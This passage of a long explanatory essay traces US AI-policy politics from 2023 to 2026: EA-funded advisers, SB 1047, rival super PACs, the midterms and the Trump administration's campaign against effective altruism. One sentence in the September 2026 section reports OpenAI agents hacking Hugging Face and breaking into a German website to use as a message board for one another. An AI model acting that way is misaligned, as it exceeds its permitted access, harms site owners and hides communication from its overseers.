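Asparouhova's evidence consists mainly of what technologists said about themselves, and people often prefer to think they are defending their dignity rather than their investments. General hostility to technology is also hard to separate from fear of AI after 2022. The New Atlantis mentions Tristan Harris, a former Google employee known for criticizing social media and appearing in the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. He became an ally of the AI safety researchers when ChatGPT made AI a public issue. Andreessen had linked to Harris's podcast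 in June 2023, in the passage about people paid by universities, think tanks and activist groups to attack AI.

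## Lobbying and campaign money, 2024–2026

In June 2023, Andreessen complained about people paid to attack AI. That October, Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon described many such jobs in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI advisers in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

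### Paid advisers in Washington

The advisers came from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped set up in 2022 with nearly $3 million. The three senators leading the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University and, in 2023 alone, more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation. Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, drafted a plan to require AI companies to get licenses. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members, and asked the recipients of one email to keep it off the public internet.

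Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies or select people who believed in long-term AI risks. Bordelon found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, though it also said the program valued ideological diversity. Nonprofits can legally pay such fellows, and others do. Bordelon's evidence shows that the AI risk movement had unusual access to lawmakers, but not that the fellows changed any bill.

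The critics he quoted were mostly not accelerationists. Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who study the harm that existing AI does, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias and privacy. Like Andreessen, they also argued that licenses would protect the largest companies. Fortune (2023) had quoted Andreessen in July as saying that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel". Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which would help smaller ones.

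The former extropian Robin Hanson said in a follow-up that December (reposted by one website as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*) that many people in tech disagreed with the effective altruists but "don't have funding or organizations". This was soon out of date. The same month, Ben Horowitz announced that Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm he runs with Andreessen, would support candidates who favored technology and oppose those who wanted to slow it.

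By the spring of 2024 Bordelon was reporting on the other side. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said in 2023 that advanced AI left him "freaked out", now wanted to know exactly what the threat was before he would write a law. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Bordelon treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as weird. The complaint is fair, since companies have a more obvious financial interest in the outcome than foundations do. But IBM had lobbied Congress for decades before the term "e/acc" existed, so its campaign is poor evidence of the movement's influence.

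### Alliance for the Future

E/acc's founders took part more directly in Alliance for the Future (AFTF), a Washington nonprofit that started in early 2024 to oppose what it called "escalating panic around AI". Brian Chau, a newsletter writer and former machine learning engineer, founded and directed it. AFTF's website lists Perry Metzger, who had started the extropians' email list, as chairman and Guillaume Verdon as a board member.

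Verdon and bayeslord had barely mentioned effective altruism (EA) in 2022, but the AFTF manifesto presents countering this opponent as a reason for the organization to exist. It warns that a "well-funded opposition", with billions of dollars and friends in Washington, London and Brussels, could "strangle AI in its crib". It also quotes Peter Thiel's warning against the idea that technology has "a momentum or will of its own". That is close to the opposite of the founding *Notes*, which tell people to follow the will of the universe. Thiel's view gives the organization a much better reason to hire lobbyists, because it implies that technological progress depends on what people do.

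The manifesto's main argument is that governments should ban harmful acts instead of tools. If someone uses the programming language C++ to commit fraud, the police arrest that person and leave other C++ programmers alone. AFTF wanted the same approach to AI, which it compared to mathematics and speech. This approach works well for fraud, because a court can punish the criminal and compensate the victim afterward, but it works badly for a disaster that nobody intended or that leaves no one able to pay for the damage, which are the cases the AI risk movement worries about most.

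AFTF does not seem to have published a budget. As a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, it can lobby without naming its donors. Its best-documented activity is a campaign against California bill SB 1047. Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* called several of AFTF's claims about the bill false, including that a new state agency would have "police powers" and could jail people for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". (Transformer is a newsletter whose parent organization receives money from AI safety donors.) Chau did not reply to Transformer's questions about his remarks. He has since left as executive director, and AFTF's website lists no successor. AFTF, the one lobbying group with an e/acc founder on its board, stayed small, and richer organizations took over the fight.

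### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations, roughly five times outside estimates for GPT-4. It also covered expensive modifications of such models.

Before training a model this large, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass deaths from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or something equally serious. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent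 such harm, hire outside auditors each year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have protected employees who reported dangers and allowed the state attorney general to sue developers who broke the rules.

The bill's sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked for changes and then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

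Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate these dangers, because different rules in each state would slow the industry and drive engineers out of California. Y Combinator, the startup investor that Garry Tan runs, organized a letter from more than 100 founders. Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress, called the bill well-intentioned but ill informed.

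The hardest disagreement was about open models, which anyone can download and alter. Meta releases such models for free, and many startups build on them. SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that other people could not cheaply turn its model into a weapon. Supporters thought this was the least a company should do before releasing something it could never recall. Opponents replied that nobody can foresee every alteration, so a cautious company would stop releasing its models and startups would lose access to them. Both views are plausible, and neither could be tested because the governor vetoed the bill.

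AFTF's claim about jail had a small basis in the early text. Developers had to certify some statements under penalty of perjury, so deliberately lying to the state could have been a crime, though doing research could not. In August Wiener removed the perjury clause and the new agency from the bill. He also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. These changes met several of the industry's objections, but most of the large companies still opposed the bill.

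Opponents also accused the bill's supporters of self-interest. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tests AI models and might have profited from mandatory audits. He gave up his stake that July. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, one of its best-known academic critics, had a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was making important decisions or handling sensitive data. E/acc supporters, who think such a law covers too much, celebrated the veto even though Newsom's complaint was that the bill missed dangerous systems. He also agreed that the state could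 not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He may also have wanted to please an industry that pays a lot of California's taxes, but we can't tell that from his message. A year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### Leading the Future and its rivals

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. The next month a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, a type of committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Collin McCune, who handles government affairs for Andreessen Horowitz, said bad policies would risk America's economic strength and national security, according to Fortune (2025).

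The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025) described the group's purpose as more ideological, to "quash a philosophical debate" over whether AI might overpower humanity. The group's leaders say less about philosophy. In Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), they argue that fast development and light regulation are necessary for jobs and for the race with China. They want one national law to replace state laws.

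Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each. Other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Axios put the network's fundraising at over $140 million by April 2026, while Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put it at more than $75 million in June. The larger number probably includes pledges and affiliated groups.

The main rival is Public First, which wants binding safety rules and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes adequate safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First's nonprofit arm in February 2026 and had given $40 million by the election. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers also gave to the network's super PACs. The AI risk movement's main election fund therefore got much of its known money from an AI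 company, although Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn had invested in that company early.

Neither side is fully open about its money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* notes that Leading the Future names its donors, while Public First's nonprofit does not have to. But Leading the Future also has a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group considers a breach of disclosure rules.

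Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry and Andreessen Horowitz. In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily against a few critics of cryptocurrency, and several of them lost. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* explains why a single-issue group can have so much influence. A party funds its candidates whatever they think about cryptocurrency, so its money gives them no reason to change their minds. A single-issue group will spend for or against candidates in either party over that issue, so a politician who doesn't care about it can avoid becoming a target by agreeing with the group.

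Leading the Future's strategy works only if politicians believe the group can defeat them. It tried to prove that it could by opposing Alex Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. As a state assemblyman, Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to have safety plans. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) gives a higher combined total of $27 million, probably because it counted more of the two camps' allies.

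Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. Leading the Future had helped to defeat Bores, but Lasher also supported AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. On election night he told both camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". No one can say how much Leading the Future's money mattered, since the other side spent almost twice as much and still lost.

### The 2026 midterms

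In the general election, Leading the Future mostly avoided close races. The Intercept found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the super PAC had reported no new donations for the third quarter. It finished with just over $20 million unspent.

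White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that a super PAC might prefer safe seats because it can give small amounts to candidates who are certain to win and then advertise a high success rate. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

The results for the AI groups, as Gage compiled them, were as follows:

| Group | Main funders | Results in November |
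|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost the South Carolina Senate race and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won safe seats and a Florida House race |
| Public First | Anthropic and its staff | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All the candidates they targeted lost |

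Gage counts 11 targets in the last row, but there were only 10, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. By her figures, groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million over the whole cycle and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. This is surprising because Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had described the safety groups in July as far behind in fundraising.

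Party explains the results much better than AI policy does, although Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, called the losers "pro-acceleration groups". Apart from Leading the Future's safe seats, Gage names 13 candidates whom the two main networks backed. All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so party alone would have predicted 12 of the 13 results. Public First supported nine of the 13 candidates, and only five of those nine won. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so their candidates might have won without AI donors' help.

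AI mattered to voters mostly because of data centers. In South Carolina the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won, although Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on the other side. Voters also opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. People can object to a noisy building or a higher electricity bill without fearing extinction, so these votes are weak evidence of support for the AI risk movement, but they do show that accelerationists now have many opponents who have never heard of EA.

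Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress that night with Public First's support. Pelosi, who was retiring, had opposed SB 1047.

### Why the donors spend

Donors might oppose AI rules because they believe in acceleration, because rules would cost them money, or because they fear that rules would protect big companies from small ones. Most of them could honestly claim all three motives. Metzger held his views decades before he had anything to gain from them, but he now runs an AI startup, and Verdon sells chips. So it helps to look for cases where the motives lead to different choices.

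A donor who mainly feared for small companies should accept a law that exempted them. SB 1047 came close to exempting them, since few startups could spend $100 million on training a model, yet Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. The firm could make the serious argument that startups depend on Meta's open models. But such a donor should also avoid allying with the largest companies, and Leading the Future took millions from the president of OpenAI. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* adds that Andreessen's seat on Meta's board is hard to reconcile with a concern for small companies.

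Events in California also count against the theory that big AI companies want regulation to shut out competitors. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, a year after Sam Altman had urged Congress to license AI companies. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had rejected licensing in 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

The simplest explanation for Meta's spending is commercial interest, which could lead its executives to oppose regulation even without a philosophy like effective accelerationism. According to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), Meta committed $110 million to its own super PACs, partly to fight state AI laws.

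Belief is harder to detect as a motive, because investors in AI profit from the policies that accelerationists want. The best test would be a rule that slowed AI but made a donor richer, such as a ban on new competitors to a company he already owned shares in. A donor who believed in accelerationism would oppose the rule anyway. Researchers could also compare investors who hold the same opinions but own different amounts of AI stock. If only those with large holdings gave money, belief would not be the main reason for the donations.

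A few cases already show that a techno-optimist can reject the political spending. *We can’t let my former V.C. colleagues buy off our democracy*, a June 2026 essay for The New York Times by the first general partner Andreessen Horowitz hired, praises the internet and the iPhone as forces for good but condemns the firm's political spending. We can't infer what motivates other investors from the views of one who has retired.

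The advertisements also suggest that winning seats mattered more to Leading the Future than spreading a doctrine. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, that called him a "MAGA warrior" and never mentioned AI. E/acc's founders wanted to change what people think about technology, whereas an ad like this helps elect a friendly congressman without changing anyone's mind about AI.

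### Silicon Valley's lobbying in the 1990s

The technology industry had already fought expensive campaigns in the 1990s. In 1996 trial lawyers put Proposition 211 on the ballot in California. It would have let shareholders sue a company and its executives more easily when the stock price fell, which happens often to young technology companies. Executives raised about $40 million to defeat it. That is worth around $80 million today, roughly what all the AI super PACs together spent on the 2026 congressional elections ($79 million, according to Stan). About three quarters of voters rejected the proposition. In 1997 some of the same people, including the chief executive of Andreessen's company Netscape, founded the lobbying group TechNet.

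The technology industry's opponents in the 1990s also had money. Trial lawyers, who wanted to sue technology companies, paid for their own campaign. Film studios and record companies wanted stricter copyright rules so that they would be paid. Religious groups supported the law against indecent material online, and the FBI tried to limit strong encryption. None of these opponents belonged to a movement whose donors thought the technology itself might kill everyone.

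The industry's opponents in 1996 also came from outside it. Engineers and executives at a company like Netscape both owned its stock, so they had much the same interest in avoiding lawsuits. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's president was funding Leading the Future while some OpenAI employees gave money to Dream NYC, an ally of Public First.

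## The US government against effective altruism, 2025–2026

By the time investors were spending money to influence AI policy, Donald Trump had already put a venture capitalist in charge of it. David Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast *All-In*, became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. When Trump presented his AI Action Plan that July, Fortune (2025) called the day a "victory lap" for accelerationists and described Sacks as their leader in Washington.

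Trump had said little about AI before he returned to office. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* reports that during the 2024 campaign he worried that faked videos could start a nuclear war, and said people had to be "very careful" with AI. But he thought AI was going to happen anyway, so the United States had to stay ahead of China.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

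In November 2025 Sacks wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex", funded by billionaires in effective altruism (EA), had taught Americans to distrust AI. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research on EA funding and a survey in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans. He blamed "propaganda money" for the difference (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

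China and the United States differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticize what the government promotes. Sacks's figures match those of a 2024 Ipsos survey in which Canadians and the Dutch were about as skeptical as Americans, although EA donors have spent much less in those countries. It would be more useful to know whether distrust in the United States rose along with the grants.

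Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, replied that technology had drastically improved human life and that AI could speed up science and economic growth. It said it funded nonpartisan work on risks that leaders in both parties recognized. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of separate groups that share a vocabulary but don't necessarily coordinate. He added that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If he is right, EA money can't explain much of the distrust.

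### Hegseth's statement on Anthropic

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attacked EA three months later for a different reason. Anthropic supplied AI to the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, but objected to its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. Hegseth demanded access to it for every lawful purpose. On February 27, 2026, he said he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage.

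He accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and called its terms of service "defective altruism". He told military contractors to stop doing business with the company, though the department itself would keep using Anthropic's models for up to six months. OpenAI then announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

Hegseth had made this statement by February 28, 2026, when people discussed it in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026), a thread on a forum for effective altruists. Later articles can make it look like part of the campaign of September 2026. Forlini, for instance, quotes it right after a Pentagon post from that month.

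The dispute had little to do with AI catastrophe. A civil liberties lawyer who had never heard of EA might have set the same limits on surveillance. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* makes a better case for blaming EA than Hegseth did. It accepts that people may calculate what is right, but objects when they think this entitles them to override constitutional processes. An elected government does have a stronger claim than a company to decide how its army fights. But Anthropic was refusing to sell a service on certain terms, not overriding a law, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else.

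OpenAI also had ties to EA. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave it $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Anthropic's early staff and funders had closer ties, although neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

### Humans First

In the spring, Sacks accused EA of infiltrating Trump's side. In March, a campaign group called Humans First had held a meeting in a New York church hall to unite left and right against the technology companies. Joe Allen, an associate of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, represented the right. One of the organizers was Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the climate group Sunrise Movement. A month later Humans First declared itself a conservative group under a new leader, Amy Kremer, who had organized the Trump rally near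 the White House on January 6, 2021.

According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, and its early money came from Open Philanthropy. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, argued that effective altruists had repackaged a regulatory program for conservatives. Sacks shared Schachtel's article and called the group a "censorship power play". Kremer replied that Humans First had become independent before she joined, and that she had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz and didn't know who he was.

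The accusation is partly right because the group began with EA money, but that doesn't make Kremer a front for anyone. She said she had joined because of stories about chatbots that manipulated children or helped adults commit crimes or take their own lives. On May 18 more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. Most of the signers had built their careers and formed their opinions independently of Moskovitz.

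The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, put EA's total spending at $5.9 billion over six years, including left-of-center political causes and general grantmaking. Most of this probably went to things other than AI safety, since Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants came to much less.

### The campaign of September 2026

By early September, the AI companies had given people new reasons to worry. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Other OpenAI agents had broken into a German website and used it as a message board for one another. OpenAI had also just released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than its earlier models.

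Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his shares were due to vest, and more than a hundred million people read his post within a day. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) argued that Coxon had feared AI long before he worked at either company and that an EA network had helped him time his announcement. Ben Goertzel, who had once recorded the extropians' complaints about government, conceded that Coxon's fear seemed sincere, and people often plan publicity for things they believe.

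Amodei published an essay saying that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected the reactions. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed but said that by "pacing" he did not mean stopping. Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down without asking anyone's permission. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the warnings were a bid for regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop". Vice President JD Vance said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop instead of asking the government for regulation.

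Sacks's test is less fair than it sounds, because an executive could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to hold back their products.

On Monday, September 14, Trump wrote a series of posts that called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and accused Democrats of stirring up panic. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he compared the fear of AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments. He also asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their companies. Later that day, Trump telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Huang was on stage at the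 *All-In* podcast's conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

The same day, a Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. The account belongs to the office of Emil Michael, the department's technology chief and a former Uber executive. He told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy, and used one of the account's images as an illustration. In October the account posted a meme of Trump under a giant glowing letter Q, and critics accused it of promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory, according to Raw Story's *Pentagon shamed after promoting QAnon imagery in Trump post* (2026).

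The following week, a memo against EA circulated in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the memo accused EA of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo lists abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds among the movement's supposed causes, without linking any of them directly to Amodei. It also names him among the people who built the EA network, which exaggerates his part in a movement that Oxford philosophers founded.

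Private money supported a similar message. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to share pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Sacks had accused EA of manufacturing opinion in much the same way.

### Polls taken around the campaign

Many Americans already took the danger seriously. In a Politico poll published two days after Trump's posts, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17 percent each of Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters called it almost certain. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found 73 percent concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 percent in favor of independent safety standards for AI companies. Respondents were much more worried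 about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

The polls are less clear on what people would give up for safety. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that the Politico respondents were split over whether to slow down if that risked falling behind other countries. In another poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 60 percent wanted to slow down even if China got ahead. Respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. In the October AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). AI still ranked only 22nd on voters' list of important issues, about level with crime.

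Forlini wrote that opposition to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks on EA began, and cited the Politico poll. One poll can't show a change, and this one came out so soon after Trump's posts that many people may have answered before seeing the posts. Anyone who changed their mind that month could also have been reacting to Coxon, the chief executives or the hacking incidents.

Over a longer period, the parties have moved apart. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026:

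| Concerned that AI could end humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

The gap opened because liberals became more worried while conservatives hardly changed. Most of those three years came before the September campaign, so the campaign can't have caused the whole change, and these figures don't show whether it caused any of it. When YouGov asked a broader question later that month, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

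### Whether the campaign was e/acc

The campaign borrowed some of e/acc's vocabulary and targeted its main enemy. Some people associated with e/acc were also close to Trump. Andreessen and David Friedberg sit on the president's science council, which Sacks co-chairs. Sacks and Friedberg also co-host the podcast *All-In*. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes the podcast as a source of both ideas and staff for the White House. A Defense Department strategy memo from January 2026 came close to e/acc's position when it said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

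The officials mostly gave different reasons, though. They argued above all that regulation would let China win. The founders did not make this argument in their *Notes*, and it became important to e/acc through investors such as Andreessen.

"Americanism" is also an odd slogan for a movement that a Canadian co-founded. Verdon wants civilization to spread to the stars and says little about which country should get there first. According to Basu, Trump likes AI for more practical reasons, because it offers him a booming stock market, enormous construction projects and technology executives who compete for his attention.

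The Trump administration and the founders of effective accelerationism differ most over power. The founders' argument against hierarchies, which Verdon used against Amodei, applies equally to Trump's idea that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs. Hegseth's demand for unrestricted use of a private company's product is also hard to reconcile with the founders' trust in markets.

Sacks and Vance also told the companies that they were free to slow down, as long as they didn't ask for laws. Anyone who agrees with Andreessen that slowing AI amounts to murder should object even to a voluntary slowdown. Sacks may not have expected the companies to slow down, but Vance advised them to stop building Frankenstein, which someone worried about AI risk could also say.

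The administration would probably have opposed AI regulation even if e/acc had never existed, because Trump's reasoning in 2024 rested only on the beliefs that AI was coming and that China might get it first. It is less clear that the administration would have chosen EA as a villain. Few voters knew what EA was, and the people around Sacks came from the part of Silicon Valley where e/acc supporters had been mocking EA since 2022.

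By 2026 federal officials were attacking the effective altruists whom techno-optimists wanted to defeat. Techno-optimists had no such help in the 1990s, when the federal government was often their opponent.

### The partisan explanation

One commenter in an online discussion of e/acc thought that most of its supporters were already rivals of the left and resented its moralizing, so when they first heard about AI risk from that side, they instinctively took the opposite position. According to the commenter, they consider a rogue AI unlikely but think it quite likely that their rivals would use AI rules to keep themselves in power, so they would accept doubling the first risk to halve the second.

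If the first risk were 1 percent and the second 40 percent, this trade would lower the total from 41 percent to 22 percent. The arithmetic treats the two outcomes as equally bad, which is hard to defend because people have sometimes got rid of terrible governments, while extinction is permanent.

Sacks fits the theory well, although he has given money to politicians in both parties. In 1995, long before the AI risk movement or e/acc existed, he and Peter Thiel published *The Diversity Myth*, an attack on multiculturalism at Stanford University. Sacks began arguing with doomers almost 30 years later. Thiel fits less well, because he later helped to fund Yudkowsky's institute.

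E/acc's founders fit the theory poorly. Their *Notes* mention no American party, and their early complaints were about managers at technology companies. Verdon did invert a prevailing view, as the theory predicts, but that view was engineers' fear of AI, not left-wing politics. The informal poll that found supporters evenly split between left and right also counts against the theory, as does Garry Tan, who calls himself a moderate Democrat. Others in the same online discussion had met radical leftists who wanted AI to develop fast so that today's powerful people would have less time to take control of it.

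Andreessen is somewhere in between. He endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016, so he did not start out as a Republican opponent of the left. But by 2023 his quarrel with activists over social media had shaped how he understood AI safety.

The theory explains the White House's position better than the movement's. Musk and Altman had also called for slower AI, yet the memo singled out Amodei. A person close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach" opposed to Trump's agenda, and White House officials considered Anthropic's staff too liberal. A 2024 survey that Forlini cites found that about 70 percent of effective altruists lean left, which made effective altruism an easy target for Republicans. Amodei's politics were not the only reason he was singled out, since he had also warned first and had already quarreled with the Pentagon.

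Some of EA's harshest critics are on the left. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), published in The Nation that same month, said EA's excesses were far worse than the doomerism Trump complained about. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter that mocks exaggerated claims about AI, refused to praise Anthropic even for standing up to Hegseth, and quoted Timnit Gebru's description of EA as a dangerous cult. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy.

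Some Republicans disagreed with Trump about AI itself. Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, said "we must slow down development of AI". According to Basu, people at the AI companies feared that warnings about catastrophe would become just another sign of opposition to Trump. Rogers, Bannon and Kremer show that this had not fully happened by September.

### A "decel president"

The administration mocked AI safety in September, but in June it had restricted an AI company more severely than any state had. In May, the abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos had alarmed the White House so much that it considered reviewing the most powerful models for 90 days before release. Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in AI, and Trump weakened the plan.

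Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took down Mythos and another model, Fable. By November it had released newer versions of both. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* says the controls amounted to a licensing system that could later cover other companies. Andreessen had opposed licenses since 2023, and even SB 1047 would not have required a license.

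The controls did not come from effective altruists. Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system. By then Sacks had stepped back from daily work and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, so other officials had more influence.

The main federal actions on AI companies up to September 2026 went in both directions:

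| Date | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Fewer rules |
| February 2026 | Hegseth's order on Anthropic | Barred military contractors from dealing with it |
| May 2026 | Plan for 90-day reviews | None, because Trump weakened it |
| June 2026 | Executive order with a weaker review | Less delay than the May plan |
| June 2026 | Export controls on Anthropic | Two models taken down |
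| August 2026 | Draft order on self-regulation by AI companies | None, because it stalled |

Jackson, Ford and Irwin (2026), in *Think people hate AI now?*, reported the last of these.

404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that effective accelerationists badly damaged their own cause. Much evidence supports this if "acceleration" means technology in general. Trump put tariffs on imported equipment, imposed a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers and tried to cut the budgets of agencies that fund basic research. All of these make it harder to build new things in the United States.

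"Decel" describes Trump's AI policy less accurately. He supported data centers, tried to block state AI laws and rejected the slowdown that the companies themselves proposed. The two harshest federal measures were both against Anthropic, which suggests that he and his officials objected less to fast AI than to a company they distrusted. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

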